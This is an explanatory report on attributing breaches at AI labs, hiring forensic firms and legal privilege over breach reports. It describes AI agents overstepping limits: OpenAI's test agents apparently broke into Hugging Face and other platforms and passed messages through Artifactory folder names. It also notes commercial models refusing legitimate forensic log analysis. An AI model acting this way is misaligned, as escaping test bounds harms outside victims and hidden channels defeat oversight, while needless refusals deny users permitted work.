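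The most striking resemblance was in a hidden record that Microsoft's programming software leaves in a finished program, listing the tools that built it. Olympic Destroyer's record was identical to the one in an earlier Lazarus program. On that evidence alone, an investigator would have given the clue a very high ratio. But in March 2018 Kaspersky's researchers reported that Olympic Destroyer had been built with a newer version of the tools than the record listed. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus program. The forgery made Lazarus a less likely suspect than if there had been no resemblance at all, because Lazarus would have had little reason to forge its own mark.

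A different kind of evidence pointed to another culprit. In 2019 Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that Michael Matonis, a FireEye researcher, had traced the attackers' infected documents to a web address that hackers had also used against US election authorities in 2016. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers with a series of attacks, including the one Matonis had investigated.

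A similar deception had worked for about two months in 2015, when intruders took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), reports that many people immediately blamed Islamic State. By June, FireEye had traced the attack to APT28, a group that some researchers associate with Russian military intelligence.

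A lab can't rely on attackers to avoid false flags, even if most states are reluctant to use them. SC Magazine reported that Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company Mandiant, thought most states were reluctant because they didn't want everyone else to start doing it. But thieves who had stolen weights would have good reason to make investigators suspect a rival state, and after the incidents of 2026, an intruder might also try to pass off an attack as the work of a lab's own runaway agents.

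### Stating how sure they are

Intelligence agencies have tried to standardise how analysts express uncertainty. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that coordinates the US agencies, assigns probability ranges to particular words. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. The 94% in the example above would count as very likely and the 56% as only just likely.

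An analyst's confidence in a judgement reflects how good the basis for it is, which is separate from how likely the judgement is to be true. An analyst might think it likely that X carried out a breach but have low confidence in that estimate because every clue came from a single informant. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. A lab could adopt these rules, which also require analysts to distinguish information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and identify what would change their minds.

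The confidence levels are less exact than they sound. According to a National Intelligence University research paper completed in 2019 and released in 2024, the directive never defined them. Most US agencies used high, moderate and low but disagreed on the criteria. All gave most weight to source quality, and only some also considered the number of assumptions or the potential for deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

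Private firms define the same words in their own ways. For Sophos, a security company, high confidence generally means consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps and a low potential for deception. It adds that such a judgement might still be wrong. Readers therefore learn fairly little from a lab's claim of "high confidence" unless the lab explains what it means by the phrase and what evidence it has.

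### Comparing a suspected copy with the original

When someone has stolen a model, the model itself may provide further evidence. If a suspicious model appears online or in a competitor's product, investigators can test whether it descends from the stolen one.

Comparing hashes identifies only exact copies, and thieves have practical reasons to alter the file. In January 2024 an unknown model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and users suspected it came from Mistral because it behaved so much like that company's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked an older model. Someone had converted this copy to a less precise number format, so its hash would not have matched the original's.

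Statistical tests can still work after such changes. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models began from separate random starting points. A layer of a neural network consists of many units whose order has no meaning, and training starts from random numbers. If two companies trained their models separately, unit 17 in one has no particular reason to resemble unit 17 in the other. If one model is a copy of the other, the two units still resemble each other, even after further training.

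The investigator measures how similar the two models are, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one model at random and measures again. If the companies trained their models independently, the original order should look like any other shuffle. Under the test's assumptions, independent models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more similar in their original order than in any of 999 shuffles. The investigator can therefore choose the rate of false alarms in advance. At a threshold of 1%, the test will wrongly flag about one in a hundred independent pairs, so anyone who screens hundreds of models needs a stricter threshold.

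Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 openly available models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked when one of the models had been trained much further. A thief who knows about the simple version can defeat it by reordering the model's units, which leaves its answers unchanged. The researchers designed another test that first matches up units that respond alike. This test worked on models disguised this way, and even when individual layers had been retrained from scratch, but unlike the simple version, it has no mathematical guarantee of its error rate.

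These tests require the weights of both models. A lab has its own but can get the suspect's only if the suspect has published them, hands them over or must surrender them to a court. A neutral examiner could run the comparison without showing either company's weights to the other.

Investigators who don't have a suspect model's weights can compare its answers with the original model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested whether a suspect's answers were closer to the original's than those of unrelated models were. On benchmarks with more than 600 models, the method found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. The share of correct flags would be lower in a search where very few of the suspects were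 derived from the original.

Another method uses the order of a model's training texts, a record that only the original developer is likely to have. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts used late in training, and developers shuffle the texts at random, so an unrelated model should not show the same pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 modified versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was about 1 in 100 million or less. The method requires these probabilities from the suspect model, and many commercial services don't reveal them. It also gives labs a reason to preserve their training records as carefully as their access logs.

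A match shows where a model came from but not who took it. The company running it may have bought it from the thief or downloaded it after a leak.

### Copying through answers

Distillation requires different evidence, because the copier takes only the original model's answers, not its weights. The copier's own model usually has a separate random starting point, so a weight test should correctly show that the two models are independent, but that doesn't rule out distillation. Comparing the models' answers might flag the copy, but investigators would have trouble telling whether it was distilled or stolen. Similar answers can also arise because both models learned from the same web pages, some of which contain text written by AI.

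The accusers therefore rely mainly on their customer records. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had matched network addresses and request details, in some cases to the public profiles of staff, and that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. That month OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access restrictions.

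These accusations combine three claims: that certain people controlled the accounts, that they meant to train a model on the answers, and that the model benefited. Account records are good evidence of who controlled the accounts, especially if they lead to named employees. Large numbers of similar questions aimed at Claude's most valuable skills would support the claim about training, although a company might also ask such questions to measure a rival's model. The benefit is the hardest to show, particularly for DeepSeek, which accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. They could check its work, but the public could not. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused and have argued for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, so their accusations need more checking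 than those of a disinterested party.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. The company had noticed suspicious use of its programming tool Claude Code in mid-September. It said the group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. China denied involvement.

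Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic's report for lacking indicators of compromise, such as addresses or file hashes that other organisations could look for in their own logs. The report also hardly explained what connected the accounts to the Chinese state. Anthropic corrected its announcement the day after publishing it. In the first version, Anthropic said the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, but they had made thousands in total, often several per second.

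Anthropic's report partly answers the criticism. The company said that it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders may have seen more than the public did. It also said that the attackers relied mostly on widely available open-source tools, whose hashes would have been of little use. But this doesn't explain why it withheld network addresses or the reasoning behind the attribution. Revealing how it recognised the group might have helped the group to hide, which is a good reason to leave out some details, but not nearly all of them.

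Readers can trust some of the report's claims more than others. Anthropic had the operators' instructions to Claude and Claude's replies, so it was very well placed to know how the operators used the model, but less well placed to know what happened inside the victims' networks. The report bases its claim about the Chinese state on evidence that only Anthropic and perhaps some authorities have seen.

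### How the Hugging Face attack led to OpenAI

In July 2026 Hugging Face had excellent technical evidence about the breach it suffered but still couldn't name the attacker. Its analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That average of one action every 12 seconds, day and night, fitted Hugging Face's suspicion of an autonomous agent, but many people can run such an agent. The Korea Times reported that the intruder had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, which would have been just as consistent with a state or a skilled criminal group.

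The best clue to the attacker's identity was probably what had been stolen, the solutions to a hacking test. These are of little use to a spy or a blackmailer but very useful to someone taking the test. In hindsight, the theft pointed to an organisation evaluating a model, but didn't show which one.

OpenAI's records established who was responsible once the two companies compared their findings. The attribution is about as strong as it can be, because two organisations with different interests had records of the same events, and the one responsible admitted it against its own interest. OpenAI said in a later update that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder.

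Hugging Face was fortunate that OpenAI investigated and shared its findings. If OpenAI had missed its agents' activity or kept quiet, Hugging Face might have been able to trace the attack only to an unnamed agent, unless police obtained records from the companies whose machines the agents had passed through. When a lab's own agents carry out an attack, identifying them depends less on the skill of the victim's investigators than on whether labs keep complete records of their tests and search them when someone else reports a breach.

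### Ways to check a claim

Publishing indicators is the most direct way to let others check an attribution. In 2013 Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese military of stealing data from at least 141 organisations and released more than 3,000 indicators, including addresses, hashes and encryption certificates. Any company could search its own systems for them. Mandiant acknowledged that publication would shorten the indicators' useful life, because intruders change their methods once they know what defenders look for. Rid and Buchanan report that the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and took almost 160 days to return to normal.

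Even so, the published indicators did not settle who was responsible. Jeffrey Carr, who headed another security company, objected that Mandiant had not adequately ruled out other actors or false flags. Others could use the indicators to confirm that the intrusions happened and were related, but attributing them to the military unit depended on Mandiant's argument, which readers could at least examine.

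A second firm can repeat the analysis, which helps most when that firm has its own evidence, for example from other victims. If it only reads the first firm's data and agrees, it has checked the reasoning but has not added independent evidence. Firms' findings are also hard to compare because firms name and group attackers differently. The group that FireEye calls APT28 is Sofacy to Kaspersky, FANCY BEAR to CrowdStrike and STRONTIUM to Microsoft, and these clusters overlap but are not identical. Davis and colleagues add that firms have a commercial incentive to publish quickly and sometimes a motive to reject a competitor's conclusion.

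Governments can confirm a claim with secret intelligence that no company has. Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said that the White House is "100 percent" confident when it publicly blames someone for an attack, as it did after the Sony Pictures hack, although the probability scale used by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence stops at 99%. Governments often withhold their evidence, so readers can seldom judge for themselves. Researchers at the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that only some official attributions contained evidence or an estimate of probability.

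The break-in at the US Democratic National Committee in 2016 shows how the two kinds of confirmation can work together. CrowdStrike investigated for the victim, blamed two Russian groups and shared its data with other firms and with US agencies. In October the US government also blamed Russia, without giving evidence. It later published technical details, which experts criticised, and an intelligence assessment that added little proof. Davis and colleagues describe these shortcomings as typical of government statements. The government had sources that CrowdStrike lacked, so its agreement still added some support, but the public could not tell how much its judgement relied on those sources rather than on CrowdStrike's data.

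Davis and colleagues propose a permanent attribution body with no states as members. It would have 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations, and small teams would investigate major attacks at the victim's request. Members would analyse the evidence separately before seeking a common conclusion, and dissenters could publish a minority opinion. The body would publish its evidence, state how confident it was and leave any punishment to others. The researchers exclude states because governments often won't show their evidence, have political reasons to accuse or stay silent, and might steer the body away from their own operations. Microsoft paid for the study, but the researchers departed from the company's earlier proposal for an attribution body, which included states.

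As far as is publicly known, nobody has founded the body in this form. It would help most with claims like Anthropic's about GTG-1002, where a lab has evidence it doesn't want to publish but might show to a small group under a confidentiality agreement. A fixed membership would also let investigators compare cases over several years and use one set of names for attackers.

The body that Davis and colleagues propose would help less with the theft of weights by a capable state. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states have enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with much certainty, and Davis and colleagues accept that their body would sometimes have to declare that it couldn't reach a conclusion without government intelligence. A body independent of states could also still have ties to the labs. Microsoft, which the study names as a possible member, is a large shareholder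 in OpenAI, so it would have to step aside in some cases, which the proposal allows.

The body would also have no power to demand records. In July 2026, Hugging Face could have asked the body for help and handed over all its logs, but OpenAI could have refused to provide any records.

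## Hiring an outside forensic firm

A forensic firm can't compel anyone to hand over records either. It sees only what its client lets it see, so the contract largely determines how useful its findings are to anyone else.

### How an engagement works

Many large companies sign a retainer with a forensic firm before they have a breach. The retainer sets hourly rates, confidentiality terms and how quickly the firm must respond. It often includes prepaid hours that the company can use for exercises or security tests if there is no breach. Without a retainer, the company and the firm have to negotiate these terms while the intruder may still be in the network. An AI lab could also vet the firm's staff in advance and show them where it keeps its model weights and how its agents' logs work.

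After a breach, the client and the firm agree on a statement of work, which sets out the questions, the systems and dates to examine, and what the firm must deliver. If the task is to establish whether anyone copied the weights between 1 May and 20 July, the firm has to consider every way someone could have copied them and state which ones it couldn't check. If the task is instead to "assist the response", the firm may spend just as many hours on whatever the lab's staff bring to it. A firm that only checks the lab's conclusions may never find a gap like the one in Anthropic's first search, which missed a whole set of transcripts.

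The lab's security chief can hire and direct a forensic firm fastest, but the firm may then have to report to the person who made the mistake. Often an outside law firm hires the forensic firm instead, mainly to keep the findings confidential if someone sues. A board committee can also do the hiring, preferably one made up of directors who don't run the company. The committee knows less about the systems and takes longer to act, but its members are less likely to have caused the failure. The lab pays in all these arrangements, though its insurer may reimburse some of the cost.

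The contract also covers what the firm may see. Investigators usually need logs, disk images, staff interviews and enough access to run their own searches. If they can only request particular records, they depend on the lab to tell them which records exist.

Finally, the contract determines who owns the report. This is usually the client, who can then decide whether to publish it. The client also tends to see a draft first. This lets staff correct mistakes, since an outsider can easily misread an unfamiliar log, but it also lets managers ask for milder wording. To guard against that, the firm can keep every draft with the client's comments and give the full set to the board. Some clients ask for a spoken briefing instead of a report, which leaves later investigators with no written findings to check.

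### The insurer's list

A lab with cyber insurance may not be free to choose its forensic firm. Insurers keep lists of approved firms with which they have agreed rates. Unless the insurer consented beforehand, a policy may exclude any other firm's fees or cover them only up to the agreed rate. The lists are useful to the lab because insurers have seen many breaches and have some idea of which firms are competent.

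But a firm on the list also gets regular work from the insurer, which generally wants to resolve the breach cheaply. Restoring a service within a week costs much less than searching old logs for three months, even if only the long search could show whether anyone took the weights. The insurer may also benefit if the firm blames a state or finds that a promised precaution was missing, because the lab might then have to bear the loss itself.

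A lab can avoid some of these problems by asking the insurer to approve its preferred firm when it buys the policy. The labs' policy terms are not public, nor is any role insurers played in the incidents of 2026.

### What an outsider adds and lacks

A forensic firm's main advantage is its experience with other victims. It may recognise a program or server from another client's case, which the lab's own team could do only if someone had published the details. This helps most when one attacker hits many companies. OpenAI was hit by such an attack in May 2026, when malicious code spread through npm, a public library of software packages. According to Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, an outside response firm found that the intrusion was limited to two employees' devices and the credentials and certificates the attackers reached from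 them.

A firm can also send extra people when the lab's team has been working around the clock, and some of the firm's staff know how to present evidence in court. Outsiders will tend to trust the firm's conclusions more than the lab's, provided they know what it examined.

An outside firm's staff may know little about how an AI lab works. Forensic examiners are used to copying and studying a suspicious computer's drive, but on a training cluster, thousands of machines run short jobs in temporary environments. The traces may also be unfamiliar. OpenAI found that its agents had exchanged messages through the names of folders in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. An examiner looking for malicious programs might see only a long list of oddly named folders, and would need the agents' transcripts to understand them. Hacking tests cause another difficulty because, according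 to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in them.

Commercial AI models may refuse to help a forensic firm analyse a breach. When Hugging Face tried to use them to analyse the July 2026 intrusion, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own machines. It said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A forensic firm without such a model would face the same refusals. When investigating an AI lab, the firm would also have to choose any commercial model carefully, since it could send one lab's secrets to another.

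No generally recognised licence qualifies a firm to handle model weights. Government security clearances cover classified information, and a private company's model normally isn't classified, so the lab has to decide whom to trust. The firm can do most of its work without touching the weights, using access logs, traffic totals and hashes that the lab's staff compute while an examiner watches. But it may well collect passwords and network plans, which would be valuable to another intruder. The safest arrangement is for examiners to work on the lab's premises, using copies of the logs that the lab's administrators can't change.

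### The firms the labs used in 2026

Little is on record about the outside firms involved in the 2026 incidents.

| Incident | Outside firm | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April | None named | Short statements by Anthropic |
| npm attack on OpenAI, May | A response firm, not named | The firm's main finding, relayed by OpenAI |
| Hugging Face's investigation, July | Forensic specialists, not named | Hugging Face's own reconstruction |
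| OpenAI's investigation of its agents, July | CrowdStrike, among others | OpenAI's own report |
| Anthropic's review of its hacking tests, July to September | No forensic firm named | Anthropic's own reports and one by Irregular |

That Anthropic named no forensic firm doesn't prove that it hired none.

OpenAI promised on 21 July to publish a technical report, and named CrowdStrike eight days later. The report described CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel" and said OpenAI had engaged it to "validate key findings". Readers can't tell from this which records CrowdStrike saw or whether it disagreed with anything. OpenAI also left the important subject of how it responds to such incidents internally for a separate review. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had detected agents scanning the research network. Staff linked the activity to a hacking test and advised that there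 was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights, and two days later the hacking tests resumed. An outside firm would have been well placed to ask who made these decisions and what they knew.

Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July under the names of four lead authors and more than 130 other signatories, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. It does not seem to have published anything by its outside specialists. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company describing the roughly 17,600 actions as those "we were able to recover". An outside firm could usefully have estimated how many the company had missed. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* noted that the company's finding of no tampering with public models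 was based on its own investigation.

These gaps matter less here because others examined the same events. The news site Breached.company counts four published accounts of the July intrusion, by OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog (which makes Artifactory), and the researchers from METR and Redwood. It says the accounts corroborate each other on the forensics. After an ordinary theft of weights, the lab's account might be the only one.

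### Conflicts of interest

The most common conflict arises when a forensic firm also sells security products. If the lab uses the firm's monitoring software, the firm may have to explain why its own product missed the intruder. CrowdStrike sells such software. OpenAI described the alerts of 27 June and 19 July without naming the maker of the "cybersecurity monitoring tool", so readers can't tell whether this conflict existed.

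Ownership and partnerships cause others:

| Firm | Connection | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | One of the first companies to receive Mythos Preview from Anthropic | It has a partnership to protect with a lab that competes with OpenAI |
| Mandiant | Belongs to Google | Google competes with the other labs and also holds shares in Anthropic |
| Microsoft's incident response team | Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI | It could lose money from harsh findings about OpenAI and gain from harsh findings about a rival |
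| Irregular | Built the tests in which several labs' models attacked real systems | It would be judging its own work and its customers' |

These connections don't show that any firm distorted a finding. A contract that forbids Mandiant's investigators from sharing what they learn with Google's AI teams should reduce the risk of leaks, but Google would still have a financial interest in the result.

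The prospect of repeat business can influence a firm even without any of these connections. Suppose a firm earns $500,000 from an investigation and expects $10 million in profit from the same lab over the next five years. If a harsh report makes the lab 10 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the firm $1 million on average, twice what the firm earned from the investigation. Softening the report is also risky, because other clients might leave if they found out. If exposure would cost the firm $50 million, softening is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 2% ($1 million ÷ $50 million). The chance might well be that low for a report that only the lab reads. It is probably higher for a published report, which victims, competitors and former employees can compare with what they know.

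Few investigators would make that calculation deliberately, but the manager who approves the final draft may want to keep the account. The pressure is greatest on small firms with a few large customers, and these are often the firms that know AI labs best.

### Irregular investigates itself

Irregular, a company of this kind, has about 35 employees and is one of the few specialists in advanced security tests for AI models, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Its co-founder Dan Lahav co-wrote the RAND study on protecting model weights. The open internet connection that let Claude attack real systems during its tests also affected models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed the affected labs in late July, after learning of the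 problem from Anthropic.

Irregular then investigated itself. On 7 August it declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than the three already known (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It published its findings a week later and said it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. But Google's case became public only when Bloomberg reported it on 18 September.

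The findings include details that would have taken an outsider much longer to discover. Irregular's engineers had checked whether their fictional company shared its name with a real one, but had missed a little-known website. Labs typically expected results within 48 to 72 hours. The attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to notice.

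Irregular didn't say how many simulations it had run, so readers can't work out the number of attacks. It traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and wrote mainly about the company with the matching name, but each of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved a different scenario. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" and of making several compromises sound like one.

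Irregular may have had a defensible reason for saying little, since it owed its customers confidentiality. But that duty is also a reason not to rely on a supplier to investigate an incident in its own product. The supplier should preserve its logs and make its engineers available for interviews, and someone else should interpret the evidence. Anthropic carried out its July review "in collaboration with Irregular". This was a sensible way to close the hole quickly, but it made the review less independent. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will keep working with Irregular, and Anthropic now sets requirements suppliers must meet before testing its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

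### PwC's review of the attack on Ireland's health service

No AI lab seems to have published a full breach report by an outside forensic or consulting firm. A good example from another sector is the consultancy PwC's review of the 2021 attack on the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service.

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted the HSE's files and demanded almost $20 million to restore them. The HSE said it paid nothing, according to Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General (2022). The attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's computer systems, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, the technology site The Stack reported. Full recovery took four months.

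The HSE's board, chief executive and management team commissioned the review, which covered the events before the attack, the HSE's preparedness and its response. According to the notice at the front of the report (HSE, 2021), PwC signed its engagement letter on 21 June, 38 days after the attack, and the letter was amended on 6 August. PwC worked from the documents it received and from interviews with selected staff, hospitals and third parties, and it accepted no liability to anyone except the HSE.

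PwC traced the attack to an employee who had opened a malicious Excel file on 18 March. The intruders then spent eight weeks in the network, and the HSE missed several signs of them, according to Computing's *Irish health service missed several chances to stop devastating ransomware attack*. PwC also found management failures behind the technical ones. The HSE had no chief information security officer and no single senior person responsible for cybersecurity. Its only written plan for recovering from such a large attack covered its system of user accounts. Its weak security was a known and persistent problem. The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds* reports that the Department of Health and one hospital had taken steps before 14 May that limited the damage to their systems.

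The board accepted the recommendations in November and published the report on 3 December, with some passages blacked out. The published version still runs to 157 pages, according to a briefing by the US health department, HHS. The HSE's chief executive announced an extra €100 million for IT and cybersecurity the following year.

The review criticised some of the managers who helped commission it, so a paying client doesn't always get a flattering report. PwC had a possible conflict of interest, because it recommended a multi-year programme of investment in IT and security, and firms like PwC sell advice on such programmes. But the findings seem to justify the recommendation. The HSE was a public body whose failure had disrupted hospitals across the country, so it would have been hard to keep the report secret. A private lab whose weights have been stolen may face much less pressure to publish,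 particularly if nobody outside knows about the theft.

### Which safeguards would work

When a board committee appoints the firm, the security chief can't choose who judges the security team. This offers less protection if the board itself approved the risks, or if the committee lets management give the firm its daily instructions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the July review, but that doesn't show who chose CrowdStrike or decided its tasks.

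A firm that has never worked for the lab has no loyalty to past work, but it could still hope for future work. The lab could bar the firm from selling it anything else for, say, two years. A new firm would also start slowly, because it would have no retainer and wouldn't know the lab's systems. It therefore makes sense for a firm already on retainer to contain the breach and preserve the evidence, and for a new firm to examine the causes some weeks later.

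A fixed scope stops managers from narrowing the inquiry when it becomes uncomfortable, but it can also stop investigators from following an unexpected lead. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January, three months before the earliest case it had first disclosed, so a contract covering only the period of the original cases would have excluded it. A better rule would let the firm widen the scope on its own judgement, within a budget, and require the committee to give written reasons for any narrowing.

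The promise to publish is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, because it makes a softened report riskier for the firm. The lab has to make the promise before it knows the findings, and the promise should cover the firm's own work. OpenAI kept its promise within about five weeks, but it published its own account. Some details would have to stay secret, such as weaknesses the lab hasn't yet fixed, and the lab's lawyers may object to publishing anything. Even then, the firm could sign a page or two listing the records it examined, the ones it asked for and didn't get, and any of the lab's conclusions it couldn't confirm.

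## How legal privilege shapes the investigation

A lab's lawyers may object to publishing a forensic report because anyone who sues the lab could use it as evidence. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial through a process called discovery. A report that lists the lab's mistakes, written by an expert the lab chose, would save plaintiffs a great deal of work. Two legal protections can keep such a report from them. Companies' efforts to qualify for these protections affect who investigates, whom the investigators may talk to and whether they write anything down.

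### The two protections

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client about legal advice. It can extend to an outside expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice, such as a forensic examiner who explains what an intruder did. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The other side can sometimes overcome this protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

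Neither protection covers the underlying facts. If 600 GB left a lab's network on 3 May, plaintiffs can ask the lab about it and demand the traffic logs. The lab can at most withhold its expert's analysis of them. Courts seldom find that plaintiffs have a substantial need for the report, because the plaintiffs can hire their own expert to study the same logs. That reasoning may be weaker at an AI lab, where a virtual machine and the evidence on it can disappear minutes after a job ends. If only the lab's investigators saw the evidence before it disappeared, the plaintiffs have a better case for seeing the analysis.

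A company would want to know how an intruder got in even if nobody could sue it. Many US courts therefore deny work-product protection to a breach report that would have been written in much the same form without the prospect of a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege is usually harder to get, because many courts require the report's main purpose to be legal advice. The party withholding the report must prove that either protection applies, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021).

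### Reports that stayed confidential

After thieves stole payment card data from the retailer Target in 2013, the card companies' rules required a certified firm to investigate and share its findings with them. Target accepted that the plaintiffs suing it could see that work. It also ran a separate investigation under its lawyers' supervision. In 2015, after reading the disputed documents privately, a federal judge in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the material from that second investigation. Running an ordinary investigation for the business alongside a confidential one for the lawyers became known as a dual-track investigation.

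In 2017, the credit-reporting company Experian won protection from disclosure for a report by the forensic firm Mandiant. Mandiant had worked for Experian before, but the court treated that work as separate. Mandiant gave the report to Experian's outside lawyers, and Experian's own incident-response team received only a redacted version. The court reasoned that if the report had been mainly for repairing the systems, the team would have received the full version. Experian therefore strengthened its legal position by withholding findings from the team best placed to act on them.

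### Capital One

The most influential refusal followed a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, in which an intruder took the personal data of about 100 million customers. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia set out the facts in *In re Capital One* (2020). Mandiant had been under contract to the bank since 2015, and a statement of work from January 2019 covered incident response, log analysis and help with repairs. On 20 July 2019 the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later the bank, Debevoise and Mandiant signed a letter under which Mandiant would do the same kinds of work "as directed by counsel" and deliver the results to Debevoise.

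Mandiant finished its report on 4 September. Debevoise sent it, or had it sent, to Capital One's legal department and board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant. Capital One paid Mandiant first from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense and then from its cybersecurity budget. In December it relabelled the investigation's costs as legal expenses, according to Willkie (2020).

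Nobody seriously disputed that Capital One had expected lawsuits, and the consolidated case eventually combined more than 60 class actions (Stark, 2020). But the bank also had to show that the lawsuits had changed the report, and the old and new contracts described the same work. The judge concluded that the bank had arranged to receive through its lawyers what it had already contracted to receive directly. He took the report's wide circulation as further evidence that the bank needed it for its business.

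Capital One objected that the ruling would encourage companies to give up their retainers or hire unfamiliar firms after a breach. The judge replied that companies could use a different firm, scope of work or team. He ordered the bank to hand over the report under a protective order, which restricts how recipients may use it, so a lab that loses a privilege dispute won't necessarily see its report published.

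### Clark Hill and Rutter's

Hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill while it was advising Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, on an asylum application, and his confidential information ended up online. Guo sued. *Court Chips Away at Privilege Protections for Cyber Forensic Reports* (Pastore, Dembosky and colleagues, 2021) describes how Clark Hill tried to follow Target's example by saying that its security supplier, eSentire, had investigated for the business and the forensic firm Duff & Phelps had investigated for its lawyers.

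The court didn't believe there had been two investigations. JD Supra reports that Clark Hill hired Duff & Phelps two days after discovering the attack, to work "instead of" eSentire. The judge read the Duff & Phelps report privately and concluded that Clark Hill would have produced "substantially the same" document in the normal course of business, according to Business Law Today's *Wengui v. Clark Hill*. McGuireWoods' *Privilege and Work Product Protection for Corporate Investigations After Clark Hill* lists the report's pages of specific advice on repairs among the points that counted against Clark Hill. Clark Hill had also shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI.

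Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, lost its claim of privilege over a forensic report in July 2021, partly because its contract said the forensic firm's task was to find out whether a breach had occurred. The court inferred that the company could not yet have been expecting a lawsuit over a breach. Rutter's had also paid the firm directly and received the report directly from it, and its IT staff had worked alongside the investigators. The court's inference from the contract is awkward for AI labs, because the first question after an alarm is usually whether anyone took the weights at all.

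Judges don't apply these criteria consistently. Less than a month before the Rutter's decision, a judge in Maryland protected documents that IBM had prepared for the hotel company Marriott, even though they included security recommendations. Marriott's lawyers had asked IBM for help with a narrow problem related to regulators and expected lawsuits.

### Optus and Medibank

Australian courts apply a related test, based on whether legal advice or expected litigation was a document's dominant purpose. After a 2022 breach at the telecommunications company Optus, the company hired the consultancy Deloitte and publicly said the review would help it understand the attack and prevent another. Optus later claimed privilege, but a judge rejected the claim in 2023 and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2024. The health insurer Medibank, which hackers also attacked in 2022, lost a similar claim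 over Deloitte's reports in 2025, although the judge accepted its claim over some other firms' technical work.

| Case | Decision | Facts that counted most |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Mostly protected | A separate investigation existed for the business |
| Experian, 2017 | Protected | The company's own response team did not get the full report |
| Capital One, 2020 | Refused | Mandiant's old and new contracts were nearly identical, and many people received the report |
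| Clark Hill, 2021 | Refused | The supposed second investigation had replaced the first |
| Rutter's, 2021 | Refused | The task was to find out whether there had been a breach |
| Optus, 2024 | Refused | The company had announced the review as a way to learn from the attack |
| Medibank, 2025 | Refused for Deloitte's reports | The reports also served business and regulatory purposes |

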